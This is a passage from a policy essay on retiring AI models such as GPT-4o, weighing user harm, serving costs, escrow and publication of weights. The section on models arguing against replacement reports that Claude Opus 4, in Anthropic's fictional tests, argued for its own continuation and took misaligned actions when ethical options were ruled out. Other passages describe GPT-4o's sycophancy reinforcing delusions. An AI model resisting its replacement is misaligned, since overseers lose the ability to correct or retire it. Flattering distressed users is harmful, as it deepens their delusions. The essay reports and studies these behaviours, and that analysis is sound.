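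An unchanging model is also easier to assess. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model name twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Safety tests of a fixed snapshot remain valid because the provider can't change the model without notice and leave the results out of date without anyone knowing.

Monitoring is a more serious burden. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT, so testing a model in one product isn't enough. Kirgis and colleagues needed two people to each grade 1,120 replies to compare two models in two settings. A provider can automate much of this work, but every old model it keeps adds more tests to run and more conversations to monitor. When an old model has few users, this work takes attention away from models with many.

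### Newer models can do more harm

Tests of how models talk to distressed users cover only part of the risk. In suits filed in October 2026, eight states also complain about AI agents that commit computer crimes. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's recent admissions about such an incident. GPT-4o is much less able to break into computer systems than the models that replaced it. Retiring it and moving everyone to a more capable model reduces the danger to distressed users but may increase the danger of computer crime.

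Better training also doesn't always produce a better-behaved model. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI caught the problem before release, which suggests that testing can work. But a provider that relies on a replacement arriving on schedule may have to choose between delaying the retirement and releasing a model it doesn't trust.

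GPT-4o is too weak to do serious damage, but that will be less true of the most capable models of 2026 when they become old. Someone planning an attack would still usually prefer the newest model they could get, so an old one adds much risk only if its safeguards are easier to defeat. A rule written with GPT-4o in mind would also have to allow for old models that are both capable and poorly protected.

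### Did OpenAI think GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep?

OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT because of low use and better replacements, but it left dated snapshots in the API. That seems inconsistent with believing the model was dangerous, particularly since Kirgis and colleagues found that the ChatGPT version behaved worse when accessed through the API.

Two other explanations are possible. OpenAI may have judged the model acceptable for developers, who build their own products with it, but not for vulnerable people using ChatGPT. It may also have avoided calling the model unsafe in public because it was facing lawsuits over GPT-4o, and such a statement would have helped the plaintiffs. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in a since-deleted post quoted by Wu, but that was one employee's opinion, not company policy.

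The stated reasons are therefore weak evidence in either direction. The API decision is stronger evidence. OpenAI will have served the model to developers for 11 months after removing it from ChatGPT, so it evidently did not consider the snapshots dangerous enough to require immediate withdrawal.

### Where do the users go?

The safety benefit of retiring a model depends on what its users do next. If they stay in ChatGPT and use a recent GPT-5 model, the tests suggest that most will be safer. Some may leave for another company's chatbot, which could be worse for them.

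In *DelusionEval*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviours at a rate of 64.1%, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and about 70% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. That version of Grok also showed relationship behaviours at a rate of 53.4%, compared with 36.0% for GPT-4o, and helped or encouraged harm at a rate of 11.6%, compared with 6.7%. Moore and colleagues advise against comparing progress across companies because the models came out at different times, but a person choosing a new companion still has to choose from the models available at the time.

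An earlier test, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), also found wide differences between companies. It scored models from 0, for bringing a user back to reality, to 2, for amplifying a delusion. A Claude Sonnet model averaged 0.26 and GPT-5 averaged 0.42. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.34, the worst score among the models tested, which included GPT-4o.

Users might also move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can detect a crisis. Nobody seems to have counted how many of GPT-4o's users made each choice. The users most attached to GPT-4o's manner had the strongest reason to look for something similar elsewhere, so the people at greatest risk may have benefited least from the safer replacement.

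### Safeguards around an old model

A provider can make an old model safer without changing its weights, by controlling who uses it, what instructions it receives and which messages reach it.

| Safeguard | Risk it can reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on messages and replies | Dangerous instructions, obvious signs of crisis | Can miss harm that no single message reveals |
| Routing sensitive chats to a newer model | Poor answers in a crisis | Takes the old model away when attached users may most want it |
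| Age limits | Harm to children | Do nothing for adults, and depend on identifying children correctly |
| New standing instructions | Flattery and other habits of style | May reduce a habit without removing it |
| Closing the model to new users | New attachments | Does nothing for existing users |

OpenAI has used most of these, including the new instructions of April 2025 and the routing that began that September. By January 2026 it had also introduced a system in most countries to predict which users were under 18.

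Some evidence suggests that such layers work. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often as through the API. Kirgis and colleagues believed the underlying model was the same in both places, so the difference probably came from something OpenAI had added to the product. They did not determine which addition was responsible.

Long conversations are the hardest to protect. Moore and colleagues found that adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect a delusion that develops over weeks. OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT detect risks that build up gradually. OpenAI says users in its internal tests had no clear preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. A safeguard that users don't notice would suit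 an old model well. But so far the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out many delusions.

Retraining would address the fault more directly, but it could destroy what people want to keep. The April update showed that a few changes to the reward signals can alter a model's whole manner, and training away GPT-4o's sycophancy might also remove the warmth its users valued. For a researcher, any retraining produces a different model. Companion users may be able to accept some change, because the model they grew attached to had already changed several times. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT.

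### Models that argue against their own replacement

Anthropic has suggested that retiring a model can itself create a safety risk. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 learned that the company planned to replace it. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly favoured ethical means of persuasion, but when the scenario ruled those out, it took misaligned actions that Anthropic calls "concerning".

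Anthropic infers that a model might act harmfully to avoid being replaced. Its response includes keeping the weights and interviewing each model about its preferences before retirement. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about being retired, but asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model.

The risk that models will resist retirement is a weak reason for the law to require continued access. The tests used fictional scenarios that deliberately removed the harmless options, and Anthropic reports no case of a model resisting a real retirement. If the risk is real, changing how models are trained and promising to preserve their weights may reduce it at far less cost than serving every old model indefinitely. Anthropic also says retirement might harm the models themselves, but calls this its most speculative concern.

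### Comparing the two harms

A fair comparison is between the old model, with the safeguards it has in practice, and whatever its users would turn to without it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* uses a similar comparison, counting a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. However, it does not count losing a benefit as a harm, so its definition would leave out much of what GPT-4o's users complained about.

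Leaving aside the provider's costs, three quantities matter for each group of users:

- *b*, the monthly benefit they get from the old model beyond what they would get from its replacement
- *r*, the extra harm it does each month, to them or to others
- *d*, the distress they avoid by having longer to prepare for its end.

Delaying a model's retirement by *t* months does more good than harm if *t* × (*b* − *r*) + *d* is greater than zero, where *b* is the monthly benefit of keeping the model, *r* is the extra harm it does each month, and *d* is the distress that preparation prevents. If *b* is greater than *r*, any delay passes this test. If *r* is greater, a delay passes only if it is shorter than *d* / (*r* − *b*) months. For example, if preparation prevents 6 units of distress and the old model does 2 units more harm than good each month, a delay is worthwhile only if it is shorter than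 three months.

Nobody can measure these quantities in a common unit. In a sum, many small benefits can also offset a few deaths, so a regulator might reasonably give severe harms extra weight. The formula still helps explain why a short delay may be justified, but not a long one, when a model is somewhat worse for its users.

The risk of keeping OpenAI's April 2025 update in service was high, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on a version that was four days old. OpenAI was right to withdraw it immediately, and a safety exception should allow that.

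When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, people had relied on the model for more than a year and got no warning. Even a few weeks' notice would have prevented a good deal of distress. The first version of GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but apparently by a smaller margin than later versions, so a delay of a few months was probably justified. After protests, paying users got another six months.

By February 2026 the replacements were better, which strengthened the case for removal. As a rough estimate of the risk, if 100,000 people used GPT-4o each week and resembled ChatGPT's users in general, about 150 of them would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that week, and about 70 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. The real figures were probably higher, because the 100,000 estimate covers only daily users and people attached to the model may have been more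 vulnerable than average.

In those conversations, GPT-4o on its own might have given about twice as many poor answers about suicide as the updated GPT-5. But OpenAI was already routing many sensitive chats to other models, so keeping GPT-4o did less extra harm than tests of the model alone suggest. The remaining danger was mostly the slower harm of sycophancy in conversations the router did not recognise as sensitive.

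Do and colleagues' findings on suicidal expression suggest that removing GPT-4o also carried a serious risk. Fifteen days' notice gave people little time to prepare, and OpenAI was willing to keep the model in business customers' custom GPTs until 3 April. Keeping it until then for existing adult users, with routing still on, would probably have done less harm than removing it in February.

The case for keeping the old model indefinitely is much weaker. Each extra month adds to the risk, while the value of more time to prepare soon levels off. These grounds would justify indefinite access only if the old model did its users more good than harm compared with the alternatives, and nobody has shown that it does for companion users. For someone who used GPT-4o to edit fiction, *r* may be close to zero, and the main objection to keeping the model is its running cost.

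## What would it cost to keep an old model available?

Providers don't publish what it costs to keep an old model running. Judging by chip rental prices, the chips for one lightly used model might cost one or two million dollars a year. A large provider could easily afford that, but it might come to thousands of dollars for each remaining user, and the provider would pay again for every other model it had to keep.

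### Why an idle model costs money

A model can answer promptly only if its weights are already in the memory of the chips that run it. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven H100s just to store the weights. Servers usually have eight. The provider has to reserve the whole server even if a request arrives only every few minutes, and it also needs spare servers for breakdowns and busy hours.

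The extra cost of keeping an old model available is mostly idle chips and duplicated work, since its users would also need chips if they moved to a newer model. Engineers keep changing the software that runs a provider's models, so they must either test each old model against every change or maintain a separate copy of the software for it. Staff also have to answer customers' questions about the old model and monitor it for safety problems.

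Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow "roughly linearly" with the number it serves, so ten models cost about ten times as much as one. Anthropic gives no dollar figure and has an interest in the answer, but the claim fits the way models run.

OpenAI has long offered many models at once, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim, though it can be raised as an objection. It shows that a company with enough customers can pay to keep many models available. Small models also cost less to run because they need fewer chips, and heavily used ones bring in enough revenue to cover their costs. OpenAI is now reducing the number of models it offers.

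### A worked example

Suppose a provider keeps an old model running day and night on four servers with eight chips each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, one server costs 8 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours, or $175,200 a year, and four cost $700,800. The $2.50 rate is within the $2.10 to $2.70 range that SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives for H100s rented on contract in April 2026.

The other rows of the table use market prices for 28 November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200 and B200 are newer Nvidia chips.

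| Chip and hourly price | Four servers, per year | Each of 10,000 users | Each of 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.50 | $700,800 | $70 | $7,008 |
| H100 at $2.95 | $826,944 | $83 | $8,269 |
| H200 at $6.88 | $1,928,602 | $193 | $19,286 |
| B200 at $9.52 | $2,668,646 | $267 | $26,686 |

If 10,000 users split the H100 cost at November's price, each would pay about a third of the $240 a year that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays. Hardly anyone would pay their share if there were only 100 users.

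These figures could be wrong by a large factor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many chips their closed models need. Large providers also own many of their chips or rent them on long contracts, so they may pay less than the market price. The market price itself depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October, but a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The example also leaves out staff costs. One engineer who costs $300,000 a year would add more than a third to the $826,944 bill.

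When chips are scarce, the rental price can understate the real cost of keeping an old model, because a server reserved for it can't serve customers who want the new one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40% as demand jumped. Anthropic's explanation that it retires models to free capacity is more convincing during a shortage like that than during a glut. Some companies now seem to have chips to spare. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers think some startups may have committed to more servers than they can use.

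The cost of a fixed legal duty to keep an old model available would rise and fall with chip prices, but the income to pay for it might not. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rental prices rose this year while the prices AI companies charge per token fell.

### How many customers are left at the end?

The cost per user depends heavily on how many people still want the model when the provider retires it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies this demand by estimating each model's weekly share of all paid revenue on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can buy access to most major providers' models and switch between them by changing one name in their code.

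Measured from its fourth week on sale, the typical model that launched among the most capable tenth on the market lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks and about 96% within a year. Its weights had not changed, but customers had switched to better models. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share.

A model can lose most of its market share and still keep most of its revenue if total spending grows fast enough. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year. Among the top models still on sale after that year, the median had kept about 9% of its early share, but its revenue was only 8% lower. That figure probably understates the decline, because OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Using those companies' growth rates instead, Zhang and colleagues estimate that revenue fell by 67% to 78%.

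Providers usually retire a model after most of its customers have gone. The median model had 2.5% of its peak share when the provider announced its retirement, and about 1% when it shut down. It had earned 88% of its lifetime OpenRouter revenue by the announcement, so extra months of service would bring in little money. But providers already keep models running for a median of eight months after their share falls below a tenth of its peak, so a duty to add three months would lengthen a period of low use that they already accept.

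The speed of decline also varies with what people use the model for:

| Use | Time for a top model to lose half its share of that use |
|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks |
| Science | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 19 weeks |
| Academia | 25 weeks |
| Role-play | 29 weeks |
| Health | 38 weeks |
| Translation | No decline in the first year |

Programmers, who account for half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, stop using a model soonest. People who use models for role-play or health questions stay much longer, which fits the evidence that companion users and hospitals find it harder to switch. These groups match only roughly, since role-play includes games and fiction, and most of the health questions may have come from outside hospitals.

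OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, as well as large businesses with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expect to migrate more slowly. A model's share on OpenRouter may therefore understate how many people depend on it when it is retired. Revenue also does not measure how much the model matters to the people still using it.

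### Cheaper ways to keep a model

Much of the cost in the worked example comes from providing immediate answers at any hour. A provider could spend far less to serve people who can wait.

The provider could keep the weights in ordinary storage and load them into chips only when someone asks for the model. The first user would then have to wait, perhaps for several minutes. Or the provider could make the model available only at fixed times. One H100 server running for four hours a day costs $34,456 a year at $2.95 per chip-hour, or $345 for each of 100 users instead of $8,269. The provider saves this money only if it can stop renting the server or use it for something else during the other 20 hours.

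Researchers could often accept even slower service, because they can submit their questions together and collect the answers the next day. An experiment that occupied one server for ten hours would cost $236 in chip time. Next-day answers would be useless to a call centre and would poorly suit someone who wants to talk to an AI companion late at night.

Engineers would have to build a system for loading old models on demand, and keep it working as chips and software change. But the same system could load many retired models, so each extra model should cost less than Anthropic's "roughly linear" rule implies. That rule describes how providers serve models now.

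Providers could also charge more for old models. Some businesses will pay more, as OpenAI's sale of dedicated capacity after a shutdown date shows, and some individuals might too. Zhang and colleagues found that providers rarely change the price of an existing model, while the price of a given level of ability falls by about 70% a year as new models arrive. Many people who stay with an old model are therefore already paying more than they need to for its abilities.

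Several providers could also place their old models with one host, which would run them all on the same pool of chips. This should be cheaper than having each company keep its own idle servers. However, providers would have to trust the host with weights that rivals would want.

### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Anthropic has tried keeping one retired model available. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, about 22 months after releasing it, but kept it open to all paying users of its Claude chat product. Developers could apply for API access, which Anthropic said it intended to grant "liberally".

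Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives several reasons for the choice. Opus 3 was the company's best-aligned model at release, researchers found it interesting to study, and many users loved its playful and philosophical manner. In its retirement interviews, Opus 3 also expressed interest in sharing its "musings", so the company gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months.

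The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* criticized the newsletter, arguing that such gestures encourage vulnerable people to believe that chatbots are conscious. It called this gambling with their mental health for publicity. This is a reasonable objection to the newsletter but a much weaker one to continued access, because a provider can keep a model available without suggesting that it has wishes.

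Anthropic doesn't appear to have repeated the exception. It said in February that it was not committing to do the same for every model, and it has retired several since. The automation company Make told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that requests to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after that date.

The case shows that a large provider can keep at least one old model available when it wants to. The terms also controlled the cost, because only paying users got automatic access and Anthropic could limit heavy use by developers. But Anthropic chose a model with an unusually devoted following, so the cost per user may have been lower than for most retired models. It also set no end date for access, so users can't tell how long access will last.

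### Who should pay?

The simplest solution is to have the people who want the old model pay for it. This works well for businesses, which can compare the price with the cost of migrating, but badly for students and many people who use the model as a companion, especially when few users remain to share the bill.

If a law let providers charge any price for access to an old model, they could set it high enough to drive everyone away. The EU's repair directive deals with a similar problem by requiring a "reasonable" price for repairs. A regulator could apply that standard to AI only if it knew what the model cost to run, so a law that used the standard would have to require providers to disclose their costs.

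A provider could instead spread the cost across all its customers. If it had ten million subscribers, the $826,944 in the worked example would come to about eight cents each a year. Most subscribers would be paying for something they never use, but the amount is trivial, and the provider earned money by encouraging people to rely on the model. This is a fair way to pay for a short transition. Indefinite access is harder to defend, because the number of old models keeps growing while fewer people use each one.

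There is a good case for using public money to keep old models available for research. Other scientists and the public benefit when someone can check a published result, and researchers need so little computing time that a grant could pay for it.

A continued-access duty would burden small providers much more than large ones. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year in spring 2026. That is about 30,000 times the cost in the example. A companion company with annual revenue of $2 million would have to spend about 41% of its revenue to keep a model of the same size on the same servers. It could use a smaller model or fewer servers, but it would still have to pay for the servers however few users it had.

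The cost would also grow with the number of releases. If the law required two years of service, a company that released a model every two months would eventually have 12 in service at once. At the example's price, they would cost about $9.9 million a year. A small company might respond by releasing fewer models, or by calling them previews if the law exempted previews. A law could reduce the cost by letting each provider choose one model in every few releases for long service.

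Many small companies don't run their own models. A companion app that uses OpenAI's API can't keep serving a model after OpenAI shuts it down, so a legal duty to keep it available would have to fall on the company that controls the weights.

Lawmakers could exempt providers below a certain revenue from having to keep old models available, but that would leave users unprotected on companion apps like Soulmate, whose owners may close the whole service. An owner that is running out of money, like the maker of the Argus II, couldn't pay for extra months of access anyway. It could more easily afford to warn users early and let them export their conversations, so the law could still require exempt providers to do both.

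## Could escrow or release of the weights replace continued access?

A retired model costs far less to store than to run. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month, a 500-gigabyte model costs about $10 a month to store, but over $17,000 a month to run on a single H100 server. So instead of making a provider keep serving an old model, the law could require someone to keep a copy and could specify who may use it later.

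A provider has four main options for a retired model's weights. It can keep them privately, as Anthropic does. It can deposit them with an escrow agent, who releases them if the provider becomes insolvent. It can place them in a closed archive that runs the model for approved researchers without sharing the weights. Or it can publish them, which nobody can undo.

### How software escrow works

Businesses use escrow when they rely on software but don't have its source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells the service, describes the process:

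1. The developer, the customer and an independent agent sign a contract. It lists what the developer must deposit and when the agent may release it.
2. The developer deposits the source code, the instructions for building the program and any other software it needs, then updates the deposit with each new version.
3. The agent verifies the deposit. The basic check is that the files open and contain no viruses. In a full check, an engineer builds a working program from them.
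4. If a release event occurs, the agent gives the customer the deposit. Common events are insolvency, the end of support and a serious breach that the developer hasn't put right. The contract also provides a way to settle disputes over whether an event has occurred.
5. The customer may use the code to keep its own systems running, but not to sell the program to others.

Escode puts the price of escrow at £750 to £1,250 for setup, then £1,400 to £1,850 a year. Verification costs from £1,500 to more than £15,000. A bank can easily afford this for its payments system, but hardly anyone would pay it to protect a chatbot subscription.

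### Escrow for AI is on sale, but usually without the model

In *AI escrow*, Codekeeper offers to store the "models, deployments, prompts, agents, and workflows" behind a customer's AI system, from $599 a month. But according to the company's FAQ, customers can't deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider, only what they built around it and any fine-tuned versions they have the right to deposit. A business that relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore couldn't use this service to recover the model itself.

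Escode says an AI escrow deposit should include the model's weights. For an application built on another company's model, it suggests depositing the access keys for that model, but those keys are useless once the provider retires the model. No major provider appears to have put a hosted model's weights in escrow for its customers.

Escrow is more useful when the company at risk is small. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a startup that trained its own model, the startup can deposit the whole system. The owner of a companion app that uses OpenAI's API could deposit the app's code, character instructions and users' saved memories. If the owner went bankrupt, another company could reopen the app as long as OpenAI still served the model.

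Keeping an app running under a new owner would require a different contract from the usual escrow agreement. The new owner would need permission to run the app for the public, and users would have to agree to hand intimate conversations to a company they had never dealt with. Somebody would also have to pay for servers during the handover. Codekeeper sells a service, from $1,799 a month, that keeps a failed supplier's system running for an agreed period.

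### What bankruptcy law adds

A bankrupt American company can usually "reject" a contract it no longer wants to perform. The customer can then claim damages, but has to compete with other creditors for the money. The U.S. Congress made an exception for customers with a licence to intellectual property in *Public Law 100-506* (1988). Under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, they can keep their rights under the licence "as such rights existed" just before the bankruptcy.

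A customer who chooses this has to keep paying royalties and gives up certain claims against the company. In return, the bankruptcy trustee must hand over whatever material the contract promised and can't stop the customer from getting it from others, such as an escrow agent.

Weights probably count as intellectual property under US bankruptcy law, because its definition includes trade secrets. But an API customer normally has no licence to the weights, only a right to send requests to a service. Mayer Brown's *Protecting Against Licensor Bankruptcy in Service and License Agreements Utilizing Section 365n* (2021) explains that section 365(n) doesn't cover servicing arrangements. Its protection also lasts only for the term of the contract and any renewal the customer is entitled to. Cooley's *A Reminder Of The Limits Of Section 365(n) Protection* adds that protection is limited when a contract's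 central purpose is something other than licensing technology, as it is in most contracts for hosted models.

A large customer could negotiate around some of these limits. VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, from the purchasing manual of Virginia's state technology agency, recommends that the contract give the customer a right to use the software from the first day, even if the customer doesn't yet have the code. It also recommends stating that the escrow agreement is "supplementary" to the licence, so that section 365(n) protects both.

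The contract should also price the licence separately from support such as hosting. Suppose a bank pays $20,000 a year for a licence to a model and $80,000 for hosting. If the contract separates the two fees, the bank can keep the licence for $20,000 a year after the provider stops hosting. If it doesn't, Mayer Brown warns, the bank may have to pay the full $100,000 for the licence alone.

Even a well-drafted contract gets the bank the files but no help using them. Finnegan, another law firm, points out that a customer with the source code may still be unable to maintain the software without the company that wrote it. The problem is likely to be worse for a large model, since few companies employ people who know how to run one.

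### What would a usable deposit contain?

Weights alone are not enough to bring back the model that people used.

| Part of the deposit | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Contain what the model learned in training | There is nothing to run |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered fragments the model reads | The model receives the wrong numbers and writes nonsense |
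| Serving code | Runs the weights on particular chips | Engineers have to rewrite it, and small mistakes can change the answers |
| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | The model may behave differently from the one people knew |
| Safety filters and routing | Catch dangerous requests and signs of crisis | Vulnerable users get the model without its protections |
| The user's history | Tells a companion about the user and their past conversations | The companion treats the user as a stranger |

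Kirgis and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, which behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, show how much the surrounding parts matter.

The user's history matters most for companions. Wu found that 63% of the #keep4o posts that gave personalised support or a shared history as a reason for keeping GPT-4o also cited trust or a continuing relationship. But users should keep their own histories, rather than have the provider put millions of private conversations in a single escrow deposit. The provider only has to let users export their histories in a format another program can read.

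A deposit should also include test questions and a large sample of the original model's answers. Without them, an escrow agent could check that the restored model runs, but not that it behaves as it used to.

The law would have to say which versions to deposit. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT4o*, a user asks for a snapshot of the latest GPT-4o, not one from 2024, so depositing only the dated snapshots would not have helped them. This user had built an app with a permanent memory, in which the AI sorted its own old memories into files, but still lost the continuity they wanted when the model behind it was no longer available.

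According to a note added in May 2026 to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), customers' fine-tuned models will stay available only until OpenAI deprecates the base models. A customer's fine-tuning is useless without the base model's weights, so escrow for one customer would require giving the escrow agent all of GPT-4o.

A second licensed host can sometimes help users more than escrow or release would. Microsoft plans to run its customers' fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, 11 weeks after OpenAI's shutdown date. Microsoft already has the weights, as well as the software and staff to run them.

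Few other organisations could run a restored GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, but Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o* (2025), a petition for the release of the weights, estimates 200 to 500 billion parameters. A model at the upper end would need one H100 server, which would cost about $207,000 a year at November's rental price. A university or a large hospital group could pay that, and 1,000 enthusiasts could split it for $207 each, though they couldn't all use the model at once.

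### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: the risk that models will act harmfully to avoid being shut down, the harm to users attached to particular models, the loss to research, and the possibility that retirement matters morally for the models' own sake.

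For the first and last of these reasons, Anthropic also interviews each model it deprecates. Staff ask the model about its development and use, and any preferences it has for future models. Anthropic keeps the record with the weights but doesn't promise to act on the answers. In the pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview process, and the company wrote one.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. It said it was "at peace" with its retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. Anthropic accepts that such answers can depend on context and on how much the model trusts the company and believes the interview is genuine.

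In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz collects replies from critics who think Anthropic went too far and from others who think it didn't go far enough. Simon Willison, the programmer who criticised GPT-4o's first removal, called two of Anthropic's four reasons "bizarre science fiction" but fully supported archiving weights. Others thought Sonnet 3.6 had been unusually guarded because its interviewers worked for Anthropic, and they wanted outsiders to ask the questions. Mowshowitz agrees that outside interviews would help, but doubts that a model's answers to sympathetic outsiders are any more "real".

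The law doesn't need to settle whether a model can have an interest in its own survival, because the benefits to users and researchers are enough to justify storage that costs $10 a month.

A more practical weakness is that Anthropic's promise could lapse if the company failed, when outsiders would most need it. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to passing the weights to someone else if that happens. Escrow would be a good way to do this, and the escrow agent wouldn't have to let anyone run the models immediately.

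Mowshowitz wrote at the time that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI companies, and neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have made such a promise since. OpenAI must still have GPT-4o's weights, since it serves the model to developers, but it has not publicly committed to keeping them after January 2027. According to Damore, xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. Those releases give users more than Anthropic's promise does, but they don't commit xAI to publishing the weights of later models.

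A legal duty to keep weights for, say, ten years would cost providers very little. It would allow a court, a regulator or the provider to restore access later, but it wouldn't give anyone access in the meantime.

### A closed archive for researchers

Researchers who want to check an old result need the original model, but they don't usually need to hold its weights. An archive could accept their prompts, run them in batches and return the answers. The main exception is research into how a model works internally, which the archive could allow on its own computers under supervision.

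The closest thing to this today is Anthropic's API access to Claude Opus 3, which developers and researchers have to request. Anthropic decides who gets access and can end it at any time, as OpenAI could with its research access to Codex. This creates a conflict of interest when a researcher's findings might embarrass the company. An independent archive would avoid that conflict, though a provider would have to trust it with the weights. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly suggests that a provider that doesn't want to keep running its old models for ordinary users could let a trusted third party run them.

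Export rules could also restrict an international archive. *AI and Intellectual Property*, from the British barristers' group 3PB, explains that sending a model abroad can count as exporting controlled technology if it contains know-how for a controlled use. A provider might therefore need a government licence to deposit weights with a foreign university.

### Home-made copies of GPT-4o

Some users reportedly tried to save GPT-4o by using the API, and GPT-4o itself, to train versions on their own computers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

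A simpler option is to connect a home-made chat program to GPT-4o through the API. This gives the user GPT-4o itself, but an older snapshot than the one in ChatGPT, and only until 14 January 2027. A user who instead trains an open-weight model on GPT-4o's replies can keep the result indefinitely, but that model is an imitation and will probably pick up GPT-4o's phrasing more easily than its knowledge or judgement.

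Damore's petition promised guides to two home builds. The smaller has 7 billion weights, at most 3.5% of the petition's estimate for GPT-4o. The larger is supposed to have 67 billion weights and use DeepSeek-V3, but that open-weight model has 671 billion. At one byte each, those weights would not fit in the GPU memory of a server with eight H100s, let alone on a home computer.

Efforts like these are common among companion users. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, found that 22% of the discussions it examined about model updates and loss included strategies for preserving a companion. Some people developed elaborate routines to carry a personality from one model to the next.

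Nobody seems to have tested how closely any of these copies resembles GPT-4o, and even a perfect copy might not satisfy everyone. Lai found that many protesters saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o and from OpenAI's platform, so moving it to another provider made little sense to them. But Damore and the petition's signers want to do that. For others, a copy that is almost right may be worse than none, since Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who kept trying to rebuild a companion could get stuck in their grief.

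### Should providers publish retired weights?

Publishing the weights would give these users the real model. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that on 7 October 2026 a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. BlueBeba doesn't want the training data or OpenAI's methods, and compares this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI would not have to run the model for anyone.

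Publishing the weights solves more problems than any of the alternatives. A hospital could keep the version it had validated. A researcher could repeat an experiment years later, and people who use the model as a companion could pay a small company to host it. None of them would depend on OpenAI's finances or goodwill.

BlueBeba also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for treating GPT-4o as obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to lock up forever. Both can be true, because a model can earn too little to justify its servers while rivals could still learn from its weights. Published weights reveal how the model is built and let anyone study or extend it, so the comparison with a finished dish understates what OpenAI would be giving away. This reason for withholding weights gets weaker as a company's old methods become common knowledge. xAI evidently considered the loss acceptable when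 it published Grok-1.

NTIA, a US government agency that advises on internet policy, notes that a developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them, and that people can remove a model's safeguards with further training and then share the result. A licence banning commercial or harmful use would restrain universities and companies but not an anonymous person with a copy.

How much this matters depends on the model. Anyone can already download open-weight models that are better than GPT-4o at programming, so publishing GPT-4o's weights would add little to the risk of computer crime. The greater danger is to vulnerable users. GPT-4o reinforced delusions much more often than its successors in Moore and colleagues' tests, and a published copy would come without OpenAI's routing, age checks or crisis messages. A host could add similar safeguards, but users could choose a host without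 them.

For the most capable models, the risk of crime is a much stronger objection to release. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's concerns about open weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds his cybersecurity concerns credible but argues that restrictions could favour large AI companies and wouldn't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It recommends regulating models by their capability and risk rather than by whether their weights are open. For retired models, that would mean assessing each one before release instead of requiring or banning release for all.

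### How much risk does another copy add?

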